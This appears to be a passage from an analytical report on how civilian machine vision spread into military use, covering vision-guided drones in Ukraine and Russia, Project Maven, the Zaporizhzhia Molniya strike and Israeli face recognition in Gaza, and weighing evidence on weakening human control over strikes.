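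Ukrainian intelligence calls for tighter sanctions when it publishes these finds, so it has a motive to emphasise Western parts. But others have checked some of its work. New York Times reporters photographed Jetson modules inside two wrecked Molniyas, and Faragasso's report relied partly on photographs posted by private individuals. When the S-71M find became public, Nvidia answered that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels", according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. In that reply, Nvidia didn't dispute that Russia had obtained the computer.

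War & Sanctions covers only weapons used against Ukraine, which makes the public record one-sided. Ukraine's forces use the same range of computers. CSIS reports that the Vector, a reconnaissance drone made by the German company Quantum Systems, carries a Jetson Orin to process its images, and that Ukraine had more than 500 of them. Vectors find targets for other drones and artillery. Nobody publishes a comparable parts list for Ukrainian strike drones, so information about their hardware comes mainly from what their makers choose to tell interviewers.

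### Pet cameras, athletes and drones

Some of the expertise reached weapons through people who had worked on consumer products. *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a Ukrainian company that grew rich selling cameras for watching pets by smartphone and now equips FPV drones with image recognition. The pet-camera company is evidently Petcube, but its co-founder Yaroslav Azhnyuk does his drone work through a separate company, The Fourth Law.

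By the end of 2024, The Fourth Law was mass-producing a module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100, and dozens of drone manufacturers had adopted it. CSIS researchers saw a demonstration in which a pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch, a red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over the flight. This is terminal guidance, because the pilot had already chosen the truck. The company was still testing neural networks that would find targets automatically. NPR's description suggests that some form of recognition has since gone into service.

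Neither account suggests that any of Petcube's software ended up in the drones. But the two products pose similar engineering problems, since both need a cheap camera and a small computer to do something useful without an expert present. Experience in making such devices in large numbers is probably more useful to an army than any pet-recognition code.

The software itself has a clearer civilian origin at the American company Skydio. Skydio told CSIS that it first developed its tracking in 2014 so that consumer drones could follow athletes. It later adapted the software for military use and moved to deep learning. Its X10D drone detects objects in ordinary and infrared video. Skydio has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, mainly for reconnaissance, so they find and follow targets that other weapons attack.

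Skydio's first drones in Ukraine performed badly because their radios could not change frequency to escape Russian jamming, not because of their machine vision. The drones, an older model called the X2, followed American military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. Skydio staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement. Transferring the civilian vision software to military use was easier than making the rest of the drone survive a war.

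Unlike the Google staff who protested in 2018, civilian engineers in Ukraine took up military work. Volunteers started the Avengers collection, and companies that had never made weapons began supplying the army. The Google dispute was about whether engineers would refuse military work for a country at a safe distance from the fighting, so it was a poor guide to what engineers would do after their own country was invaded.

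Russian arms makers also looked for civilian help. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, Alexei Florov, a co-founder of the drone maker Albatross, told the Russian defence ministry in 2023 that his company was negotiating with the team of Stanislav Ashmanov, an AI entrepreneur, over a guidance system for FPV drones. Florov's message doesn't show that Ashmanov's team delivered anything.

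## How fast did vision-guided drones spread in the war in Ukraine, and how well do they work?

Vision-guided drones appeared in combat in Ukraine in 2023, and Ukrainian units were using them regularly by 2025. No published count shows that they made up most of either side's drones by December 2026. The verdict on claim 3, that the capability would spread quickly beyond the leading militaries, therefore depends on how much use counts as spreading.

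### The first lock-ons, 2023 and early 2024

According to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, Russian forces first used machine vision on drones with the Lancet-3 loitering munition in mid to late 2023. The software stores an image of the target and follows it. Ukrainians had already shown an Nvidia Jetson computer from a dismantled Lancet in March 2023, so Lancets probably carried the computer for some months before anyone saw clear signs of the software in use.

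The Lancet's target lock was unreliable. In footage from late January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Software that tracks a stored patch of an image can switch to something similar nearby, which may be what happened. Other videos showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but not attacking camouflaged targets. Each side mostly publishes its successes, so these videos probably make the Lancet look better than it was. In February 2024 Western experts questioned how automated the Lancet was and whether it could reliably recognise objects.

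Ukraine publicly announced its own vision-guided drones slightly later. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital transformation minister, said in February 2024 that Ukraine would soon have its own equivalent of the Lancet with machine vision, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated such drones in March. But *The war in Ukraine is spurring a revolution in drone warfare* (2023), a news report from that July, had already described a Ukrainian drone that stayed locked on a preselected target despite Russian jamming. Ukraine therefore seems to have tried the technology in combat at about the same time as Russia, months before the March demonstrations.

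In *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, CNAS analyst Pettyjohn (2024) criticized premature headlines claiming that drone swarms were already choosing their own targets. Pettyjohn concluded that drones of all kinds had not fundamentally changed the character of war.

### Why jamming made terminal guidance valuable

The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone steers by live video, so the drone needs a working radio link until it hits. A jammer breaks the link by transmitting powerful noise on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, Russia uses portable jammers to protect an area of roughly 200 to 300 metres around something valuable, and larger equipment with big generators to disrupt signals over much greater distances.

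Terminal guidance is a good way to counter portable jammers. If a pilot marks a tank from 500 metres away, the software can fly the drone through the jammed area without radio contact. A drone travelling at 100 km/h would cover the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds.

The software also helps when Russia is not jamming the radio signal. Hills and buildings can block the signal as a drone descends towards its target, and Ukraine's own jammers interfere with its drones. CSIS's interviewees also reported that the signal could lag by two to three seconds, and a truck driving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time.

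The VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, deals with jamming both on the way to the target and during the final approach. The pilot flies the drone by hand and watches a display of signal quality. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot finds a target and locks on, the software flies the final approach, though the pilot can still make small corrections if the link survives.

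However, terminal guidance can't help a drone that never gets near a target. In the summer of 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company said that Russian forces were placing jammers along the front line rather than beside the things they wanted to protect, so pilots struggled to keep contact with their drones after launch. He also blamed weak guidance algorithms for slow progress. Another manufacturer, who had been testing machine vision for almost two years, said in May 2025 that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly longer distances, but that quadcopters often could not get within range of a target.

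### The fibre-optic alternative

Jamming also gave armies a reason to control drones without radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries the video and the pilot's commands. There is no radio link to jam, and the pilot can see the target until impact. The drone needs no recognition software, but it has to carry the spool, and the cable can snag.

Fibre-optic drones are controlled through a cable, much like the wire-guided missiles that have existed for decades. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russian developers worked on them alongside machine vision because they did not want to wait for machine vision to mature. From mid-2024 the drones caused Ukrainian forces serious trouble, since they were simple enough to make in large numbers and accurate enough to hit armoured vehicles. A year later Ukraine was still trying to catch up with Russian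 production, and a Ukrainian company commander said the army was concentrating on fibre-optic drones.

By April 2026 Ukraine had apparently overtaken Russia in the use of fibre-optic drones. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reported that 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones used fibre-optic control. It gave no source for the percentages, so they are only a rough guide.

A third response was to keep the radio and change its frequency. Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, is based on 38 interviews. It reports that in 2023 most FPV drones used two main frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they operated from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and there were not enough jammers to cover the whole range.

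Jamming therefore pushed armies towards automation, as Brundage and colleagues had hinted in 2018, but in 2024 fibre-optic cable solved the problem sooner and more reliably than machine vision did.

### From trial batches to standard equipment

In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones that year, so the order equaled about 0.5% of production. Russia was also moving slowly. In June 2024 its developers first presented the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target an operator has chosen. They announced serial production only in May 2025.

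The Institute for the Study of War judged on 2 June 2025 that neither side had used drones with AI or machine learning "on the battlefield at scale". It did not say how many drones "at scale" meant, and its judgement covered more ambitious projects as well as terminal guidance. It said Ukraine lacked investment, computing power and AI specialists, and constantly had to supply the front with equipment that already worked. It also warned that the Kremlin's attempts to take control of Russia's volunteer drone makers could slow them down.

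In September 2025 Vyriy, a large Ukrainian drone maker, and Azhnyuk's company The Fourth Law announced mass production of an FPV drone with a terminal guidance module as standard. Buyers previously had to fit one themselves or order it specially. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones and they're already winning*, describes the drone, the Vyriy-10, as one of the most widely used at the front. In November, Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, relayed a *Le Monde* report that units were using the module for the last 400 to 500 metres of flight. One front-line unit had ordered the first batch after a demonstration, despite early scepticism.

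In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, military journalist Axe (2026) dates the first large-scale use of vision guidance on FPV drones to 2025. Fixed-wing "middle strike" drones, which attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the contested zone, followed in 2026 and repeatedly hit Russian convoys from that spring. Axe contrasts this with the experience of Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian FPV team between late 2024 and early 2025 and left disillusioned, partly because jamming defeated the drones so easily.

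Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Smart weapons* (2026) that units were using more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, and that over 200 Ukrainian companies were producing AI-enabled drones. The ministry aims to put computer vision and AI on every drone at the front.

These figures are counts of designs and companies, not of guided drones. One design might account for 100,000 drones and another for 50. The ministry also counts broadly, as the 46 AI products on its online marketplace for military units include optical stabilisers as well as target recognition and terminal guidance. The goal of 100% implies that many front-line drones still had neither computer vision nor AI.

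The best later count covers only the Hornet, a loitering munition. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) reported for the defence publisher Janes that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September. A defence source said that most of the strikes used AI guidance. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded Perennial Autonomy, the American company that makes the Hornet.

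Ten thousand Hornets in three months equals the whole AI drone order of 2024. Molloy puts Ukraine's average drone use in 2025 at more than 200,000 a month, or over 600,000 in three months, so the Hornets would be less than 2% of the total. The share of guided drones is higher than that, because the figure leaves out FPV drones with guidance modules, and nobody has published how many of those there are.

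The share of strikes made by drones of all kinds is much better known. President Zelensky put it at over 80% for 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones now account for over 80% of all strikes on enemy targets* (2026). In September 2026 Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, put it at over 95%, according to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). These percentages show how much Ukraine depends on drones, but not how often the drones use machine vision, because a person could have steered most of them all the way to the target.

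In September 2026 an unnamed Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia flew autonomously. The source meant that the drones followed pre-programmed routes, which a drone can do without a camera.

Some long-range drones do use cameras. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites the defence ministry's account of drones that navigate by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images, much as Tomahawk missiles did with DSMAC, and then look for military equipment near the end of the flight. Russia has comparable weapons. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that Russia began working on such technology in 2023.

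### How often do guided drones hit?

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation, mainly during the final approach, raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to 70–80%. Units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS summarises this as a three- to fourfold improvement, although its ranges imply an improvement of between 3.5 and 8 times.

The benefit of guidance depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that cheap FPV missions usually succeed only 10–15% of the time, but highly skilled pilots typically manage 30–50%. Guidance would therefore roughly double a highly skilled pilot's success rate.

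The estimates come from people who use or sell the drones, and they cover a period when guided drones were rare. Crews may have saved them for the most suitable targets and weather. The success rate also depends on where the counting starts. If a unit launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough for the pilot to lock on, and 30 of those hit, the success rate is 75% from lock-on but 30% from launch. CSIS's term, "target engagement success rate", could mean either. Counting from lock-on would overstate the advantage of guided drones if the figure for ordinary drones counted every launch.

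Manufacturers and the press have made more modest claims since then. The Fourth Law says its module makes strikes two to four times as effective. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) repeats a figure cited by BFBS Forces News, a British military broadcaster, that AI-assisted targeting makes inexperienced operators up to four times as effective. If novices start at 10–15%, a fourfold gain would raise them to 40–60%, about the level of a very good pilot without help. The two claims may share an origin, so their agreement is weak evidence for either.

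Novices could plausibly gain a lot, because the software handles the part of the flight that takes the most skill. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying took extensive practice. For an army short of trained pilots, shorter training could matter more than a few extra points of accuracy.

*Ukraine drones AI swarms* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, said in September 2025 that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. If vision-guided drones had been both common and several times as effective as others, that share would probably have risen, unless Russian defences were improving even faster. The simplest explanation is that most drones still had no vision guidance.

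The main technical complaints were about moving targets and recognition range. The manufacturer who spoke in May 2025 called the technology "raw" and said that it worked "mediocrely" on front-line drones, that the drones had trouble following moving targets, and that their cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. If a pilot can lock on only within 400 metres of the target and a jammer reaches 300 metres, a drone flying at 100 km/h crosses the gap in about four seconds, which is all the time the pilot has to lock on.

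Other developers claimed much better performance. CSIS reported that the range of target recognition had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. ZIR said its software could lock on from 1 km and hit vehicles moving at 64 km/h, and the VGI-9 could supposedly handle 80 km/h. Different cameras may explain part of the gap, since many FPV drones carry cheap analogue ones with poor resolution. Some of these figures also come from companies describing their products' best performance.

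Vision-guided drones have probably become better at hitting moving vehicles since early 2025. Axe's account of the attacks on Russian convoys suggests this, though it doesn't include the number of drones that missed. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv in which a pilot selected an old car driving along a dirt road, let go of the control stick and watched the drone fly to it. Nobody was jamming the drone or shooting at it, and the car's driver worked for the company.

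Even a hit may not destroy the target. Operators told CSIS that guided drones strike within a "reasonable" radius, so a drone will probably hit a tank but may miss its weakest part. A skilled pilot with a clear picture, perhaps through a fibre-optic cable, can aim at that part.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine also specifies that the 70% figure for its Avengers software means it detects that share of the enemy equipment visible in the video streams. This figure measures recall, and the ministry does not give the number of false alarms. Each detection takes 2.2 seconds.

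### First use, regular use and majority use

The table compares three yardsticks for the spread of drones with terminal guidance.

| Yardstick | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| First reported use in combat | Mid to late 2023, on the Lancet-3 | By July 2023 |
| Regular use | Probably 2025 | 2025 on FPV drones, 2026 on mid-range drones |
| Majority of all drones | No evidence by December 2026 | No evidence by December 2026 |

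The evidence for regular use is weaker for Russia. By May 2025, its forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day of a newer model with an onboard Jetson, but in test groups of two to six. The Lancet was still in production in 2026, but nobody has published how often operators used its target lock.

By the first measure, the spread took about five and a half years from the publication of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018. Regular use took about seven. In early 2023 the front was full of drones, but nearly all of them were under manual control, and an observer could reasonably have called the 2018 warnings exaggerated. By the summer of 2026, guided drones were hitting convoys far behind the lines.

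Under Claim 3, either vision-guided weapons or target-finding software would be in use by early 2023. In Ukraine, the Avengers volunteers were using such software to track Russian columns in 2022, but vision-guided weapons came a few months after the deadline. The Turkish Kargu-2 may have met the deadline in Libya, but that case is disputed. The claim is true as worded, but it would get only half a mark if it covered weapons alone.

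Ukraine was also unusually well placed to adopt vision-guided drones quickly. It had experienced software engineers and foreign help, and Russian jamming made the technology urgent, so its speed is a poor guide to how quickly an army at peace would adopt the same tools.

Majority use is the hardest measure to apply because neither government publishes how many guided drones it uses. Production is also growing. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the industry's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. One million guided drones would be about an eighth of that, and at full production the ministry would need guidance on all 8 million to reach its goal.

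## Did human control over strikes weaken as predicted?

A pilot using terminal guidance still picks the target. In 2018 the academics who backed Google's protesting employees expected that commanders would come to trust the software and let it pick targets too. Claim 5 is correct if human review of targets has either weakened or disappeared. Weakening is hard to judge because almost nobody measured how carefully officers examined targets before the software arrived. Most of the evidence that review has disappeared comes from armies at war and companies that sell drones.

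### Faster approval of Maven's proposals

In her book on Project Maven, Manson quotes an American officer who described agreeing with the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus takes this as a sign that people's role is shrinking, although Maven still leaves the decision to them.

How worrying the remark is depends on how often the software was right. If 99% of its proposals were correct, ten in a row would all be correct about 90% of the time, and quick acceptance would do little harm. If only 60% were correct, all ten would be correct less than 1% of the time, so an officer who accepted them all would almost certainly be accepting mistakes. Maven's public 60% score doesn't show how often its proposals were correct, because it probably measures recall, the share of real objects that the software found. It is also unclear whether the officer was agreeing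 that a box contained a truck or approving a strike, which is a much bigger decision.

The June 2025 SIPRI study by Blanchard and Bruun still gives a reason to worry. As Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN summarise it, automation bias may lead operators to trust a computer's recommendation over their own judgement even when the computer is wrong. In the extreme case, the operator approves a strike without assessing anything, and the software works much like an autonomous weapon, though a person legally has the last word. This is an argument about how people are likely to behave, and it doesn't measure what officers did. Molfar and AIN also cite a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, which found that real control depends on the quality of the display, the operator's training and the time available, as well as on having a cancel button.

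The "human in the loop" principle requires a person to approve each attack. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls it "a nonsensical argument" because operators are nearly always under pressure to defer to the software. His point about pressure is stronger than his claim that an operator who disagrees with the software and turns out to be right changes nothing. That claim seems wrong, because if an officer rejects a target that turns out to be a school bus, the people on the bus survive.

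Maven's staff savings show how the pressure could grow. If about 20 people can match a cell of over 2,000, as Probasco reported from the Army's exercises, each handles roughly a hundred times as much work. Some of the time saved had been spent moving data between systems, and losing that time does no harm. Nobody has published how long officers spent considering a typical target before and after Maven.

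Review without the software could also be poor. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians without any involvement from Maven. One member of the Maven team later argued that the civilians would have lived if resistance had not delayed the project, though nobody can test that.

General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it was using Maven to help Ukraine, agrees that Maven is a weapons system and expects that "all this stuff will become automated". This evidence makes weaker human review plausible, but the public case for it in the American military consists mostly of a good theory and one officer's remark.

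### What the UN experts wrote about Libya

The Kargu-2 is often called the first drone to have hunted people by itself. The claim comes from a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo there. The panel wrote that when forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated in 2020, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" pursued and attacked them. It said these systems had been programmed to attack without needing a data connection to the operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

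The panel did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, nor did it say that one had killed anyone that way. Its use of "or" leaves unclear which weapons hit the convoys. Terminal guidance also works without a data connection once an operator has marked a target, although the panel's use of "find" suggests that it meant more than that. STM, the Turkish manufacturer, denies that the drone attacked without an operator. The panel's account is therefore good evidence that such a weapon was in Libya but weak evidence of how it was used.

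### Bakhmut and Sumy

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told *New Scientist* in June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut two years earlier, with no link to an operator and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. He said pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

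Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes this as a one-off test. UNITED24 Media notes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence that it killed anyone. Drone makers profit from a reputation for advanced technology, so his word is weak evidence. However, he had less reason to invent a test that appears to conflict with Ukraine's rules.

The V2U, a drone that Russia was using mainly in the Sumy region in June 2025, left more physical evidence. Reports conflicted about whether it selected its own targets or an operator could control it, and later finds help explain why. According to CSIS, the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, while those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other communications link.

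CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS believes the drones did this autonomously, but V2Us recovered in the following weeks still had modems, so an operator could have redirected the group. The drones from the autumn are better evidence of autonomous targeting because nobody could have sent them new orders. But they could still have flown to coordinates stored before launch, and DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that on some V2U flights a person had already picked the target.

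CSIS also writes that the V2U "reportedly" runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a free successor to Redmon and Farhadi's detector. This is the most direct evidence so far for claim 2, that someone has built a public detector into a weapon, and it makes that claim considerably more likely.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case involves the Molniya, a much cruder, small plane made of foam and plywood that Russian volunteers first built in garages for about $300 each. *“Molniya” with AI*, published by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch in October 2025, describes the plane's AI as a video tracker whose label makes it sound more advanced than it is. CSIS likewise describes software that follows a contrasting, moving patch of the image after an operator marks it, without identifying whether the patch is a tank or a tractor.

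By Ukrainian accounts, Russia began testing a more capable version in May 2026 over Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 km from the front. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, wrote on 3 July that a Molniya drone with a camera and a computer, but no control antenna, had struck a Ukrainian facility. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials suspected the 50th Varyag drone brigade, working alongside Rubicon, a unit Russia uses to test new drones.

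On 6 July about six Molniyas flew into the city, and Ukrainian air defences detected no radio signals from any of them. One headed for a gas station, failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

For *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, the New York Times investigation that Meduza summarised, Kramer (2026) spoke to the forensic team, air-defence commanders and drone experts. They concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and left its software to pick the exact target there, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians. CSIS had earlier written of civilian casualties from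 the V2U, so "first" may apply only to deaths. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

The table separates what investigators found from what they inferred.

| Finding | Who has seen the evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | Ukrainian investigators; reporters, in two other Molniyas; Nvidia, from photographs | The drones could run a neural network |
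| No antennas and no radio signals | Ukrainian investigators and air-defence crews | Nobody was steering the drones |
| Stored images of the terrain | Ukrainian investigators | The drones navigated by camera |
| Code showing kinds of target, such as propane tanks | Ukrainian investigators | The drones could recognise these objects |
| Propane tanks as the target on 6 July | Nobody directly | An inference from the code and the route |

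The code is the most important evidence, because the parts alone would also fit a drone that simply flew to a point on a map. DroneXL argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson, but these drones also steered by comparing the ground with stored images, which a Jetson can do. Only the Ukrainian side is known to have read the code, and Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russian weapons are out of control. Meduza also points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article.

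The Ukrainian account is still probably right, since officials let reporters photograph the hardware, Nvidia confirmed what it was, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack. But even if every detail is correct, a person chose the gas station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says the software selected the "final aim point", a more careful description than most headlines gave. Russia's upgraded Lancet reportedly aims for the weak spots of a vehicle that an operator has picked, and few people would call that choosing a target. A gas station has many more things to hit than a tank, including cars and people, so this case falls somewhere between terminal guidance and autonomous target selection.

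The deaths are also a poor example of recognition software's errors, because the drone crashed before it reached anything it had been trained to recognise. A pilot watching live video might have avoided the wall or seen the people beside it. But Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor said that Russian drones had struck the city's gas stations 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four people. People decided to attack gas stations in a city, and a final check by the same people would probably not have saved anyone.

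### Ukrainian and American rules

Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage of an attack, according to UNITED24 Media. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons. The ministry's rule therefore seems to be internal, and outsiders can't easily tell what exceptions it allows.

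In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had just dismissed as defence minister, said that Ukraine had used strikes on occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses targets with no radio link to a pilot. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reported that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone.

This is perhaps the best evidence for claim 5, because Fedorov was describing his own country's weapon and had recently run the ministry that forbade such use. He is hardly a neutral witness, though, since he named the weapon among the technologies he might work on in the private sector. In May, while still minister, he called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" in Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* (2026). His aides said then that the technology mostly identified military equipment, not soldiers.

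American policy does not require a person to approve every target. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also puts most weapons that would choose their own targets through an extra review by senior officials. It doesn't define "appropriate", so a commander could meet the requirement by judging carefully before launch and leaving the rest to the weapon. The update that the president ordered in June 2026 may change even this wording.

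The Pentagon is also pursuing autonomous weapons. Its latest budget request includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, and Manson reports work on a drone that selects and fires at targets at sea. There is no public evidence that American forces have used a camera-guided weapon against people without a person choosing them as targets. The policy does not rule out such use, and governments had agreed only to start drafting international rules by late November 2026.

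### Trust, or the loss of radio contact?

The academics expected human review to fade because the software would become reliable. In Ukraine and Russia, the loss of radio contact explains the change much better. Russia fitted the V2U with a single satellite-navigation module, probably because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable, and later removed the modem. Beskrestnov expects Russia's Shahed drones to start identifying targets with neural networks too. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he predicts that jamming will eventually cover all of Russia too, so Ukraine's long-range drones will need another way to fly.

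Beskrestnov says that Russia is testing a fibre-optic Molniya drone, which an operator would steer all the way to the target. Russian commanders would have little reason to develop it if they mainly wanted to replace pilots with trusted software. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both armies had already turned to fibre-optic drones after difficulties with machine learning. The armies were looking for any method that survived jamming, and some of those methods removed the operator.

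An army also has less need to trust autonomous weapons when they are cheap. Molfar and AIN argue that even a 25% error rate would hardly matter to an army that can launch enough of them. CSIS puts the Lancet at about $50,000. If a Molniya with a Jetson costs $1,000, which is a guess based on the price of its parts, Russia could launch 50 for the price of one Lancet and expect about 37 to attack the right sort of object. The other 13 might hit anything, but Russia attacks gas stations, so it may not mind much. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, thinks the Russians are using the attacks to find the system's mistakes and fix them. If so, they deployed it to make it more reliable, much as Cukor wanted to improve Maven by using it in real wars.

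Trust in the software is a more plausible explanation for Maven, since American staff usually have good communications and could take longer over each target. But competition may matter as much, because a commander could automate to keep up with rivals without trusting the software at all. Donahue told Manson that "your adversaries are going to choose for you", meaning that the United States would have to automate if its rivals did.

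### Was it a short step?

The strike in Zaporizhzhia came a little over eight years after the academics called unsupervised killing "just a short step" away. Neither army in Ukraine had vision-guided weapons in combat until 2023, when most of that time had already passed. The reported test near Bakhmut came about a year after those weapons entered combat, the V2U without a modem a little over two years after, and the Zaporizhzhia strike three years after.

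Opinion at the front changed more slowly than the weapons did. In early 2025, Bondar told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that her contacts in the Ukrainian military felt very far from real killer robots. By that autumn, Ukraine was recovering V2U drones that operators had no way to contact.

The step to strikes without human review was technically short, as Molfar and AIN also argue, but it took a war with heavy jamming to push armies into it. Claim 5 deserves about three-quarters of a mark. Human review has very probably disappeared for some Russian and Ukrainian drones, but the known cases are few and mostly experimental, and there is little evidence that review has weakened elsewhere. The academics were writing about American drones, and no one has documented an American drone striking without review.

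## Did the same transfer happen in Israel and China?

Civilian machine vision reached military use in Israel, where intelligence officers used a free consumer photo service to match Palestinian faces. In China, researchers have trained free detectors on military targets and the army has asked private companies for target-recognition software, but no public evidence shows that such software is in service. Claim 3 covers only forces outside the United States, China, Russia and Israel, so the evidence from these two countries applies only to claims 1, 2 and 4.

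### Google Photos and Corsight in Gaza

In March 2024 The New York Times reported that Israeli military intelligence was running a face recognition programme in Gaza. The programme combined software from Corsight, a private Israeli company, with Google Photos, a service for storing and searching pictures.

Face recognition software converts each face into a long list of numbers, which should be similar for any two photographs of the same person. Google Photos uses these numbers to group a user's pictures by person, and the user types in each person's name. Israeli officers uploaded a database of known people and used its search function to identify others, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Times report. Corsight's software picked out faces in crowds and in grainy drone footage.

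One unnamed Israeli official told the Times that Google Photos outperformed rival face recognition products and had helped to make a "hit list" of people suspected of joining the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. If the official is right about its performance, a free product worked better than software from a specialist supplier.

Google's terms forbid using Google Photos to promote activities that cause people "serious and immediate harm". The Intercept's *Google Won’t Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software* (2024) reports that a company spokesperson, Joshua Cruz, would not explain how the hit list fitted that rule. He answered only that Google Photos is a free, widely available product that groups similar faces, and that it "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs". This is accurate but irrelevant, because the army already had the names and only needed to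 match the faces.

Some of the matches were wrong. Soldiers detained and beat the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha after the software picked him out, and he said they later told him it had been a "mistake". Errors like this are hard to avoid when few of the people scanned are wanted. Suppose soldiers scan 100,000 people, of whom 500 are wanted. If the software recognises 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches only 0.5% of the others, it will produce 450 correct matches and about 500 false ones. Israel has not published real figures.

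The programme seems to have been in regular use. The three security officials who described it to the Times complained that it wasted time and resources, which they would be less likely to say about a small trial. According to the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, the UN's humanitarian office had also reported in November 2023 that soldiers were making displaced people go through what looked like a facial scan. Most other accounts of the programme trace back to the Times.

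Israel therefore meets claim 1, on analysing surveillance images, if a face in drone footage counts as an object. It also comes close to meeting claim 4, because Google Photos, a service first made for sorting family pictures, helped officers decide whom to look for. But reporters have documented only arrests and interrogations as consequences, and nobody has publicly linked an air strike to a match from the service.

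Google launched Photos in 2015, so the lag was about eight years. The lag probably had more to do with the timing of the war than with the pace of the technology, since the software was good enough for the purpose years earlier.

### Commercial AI and drone video

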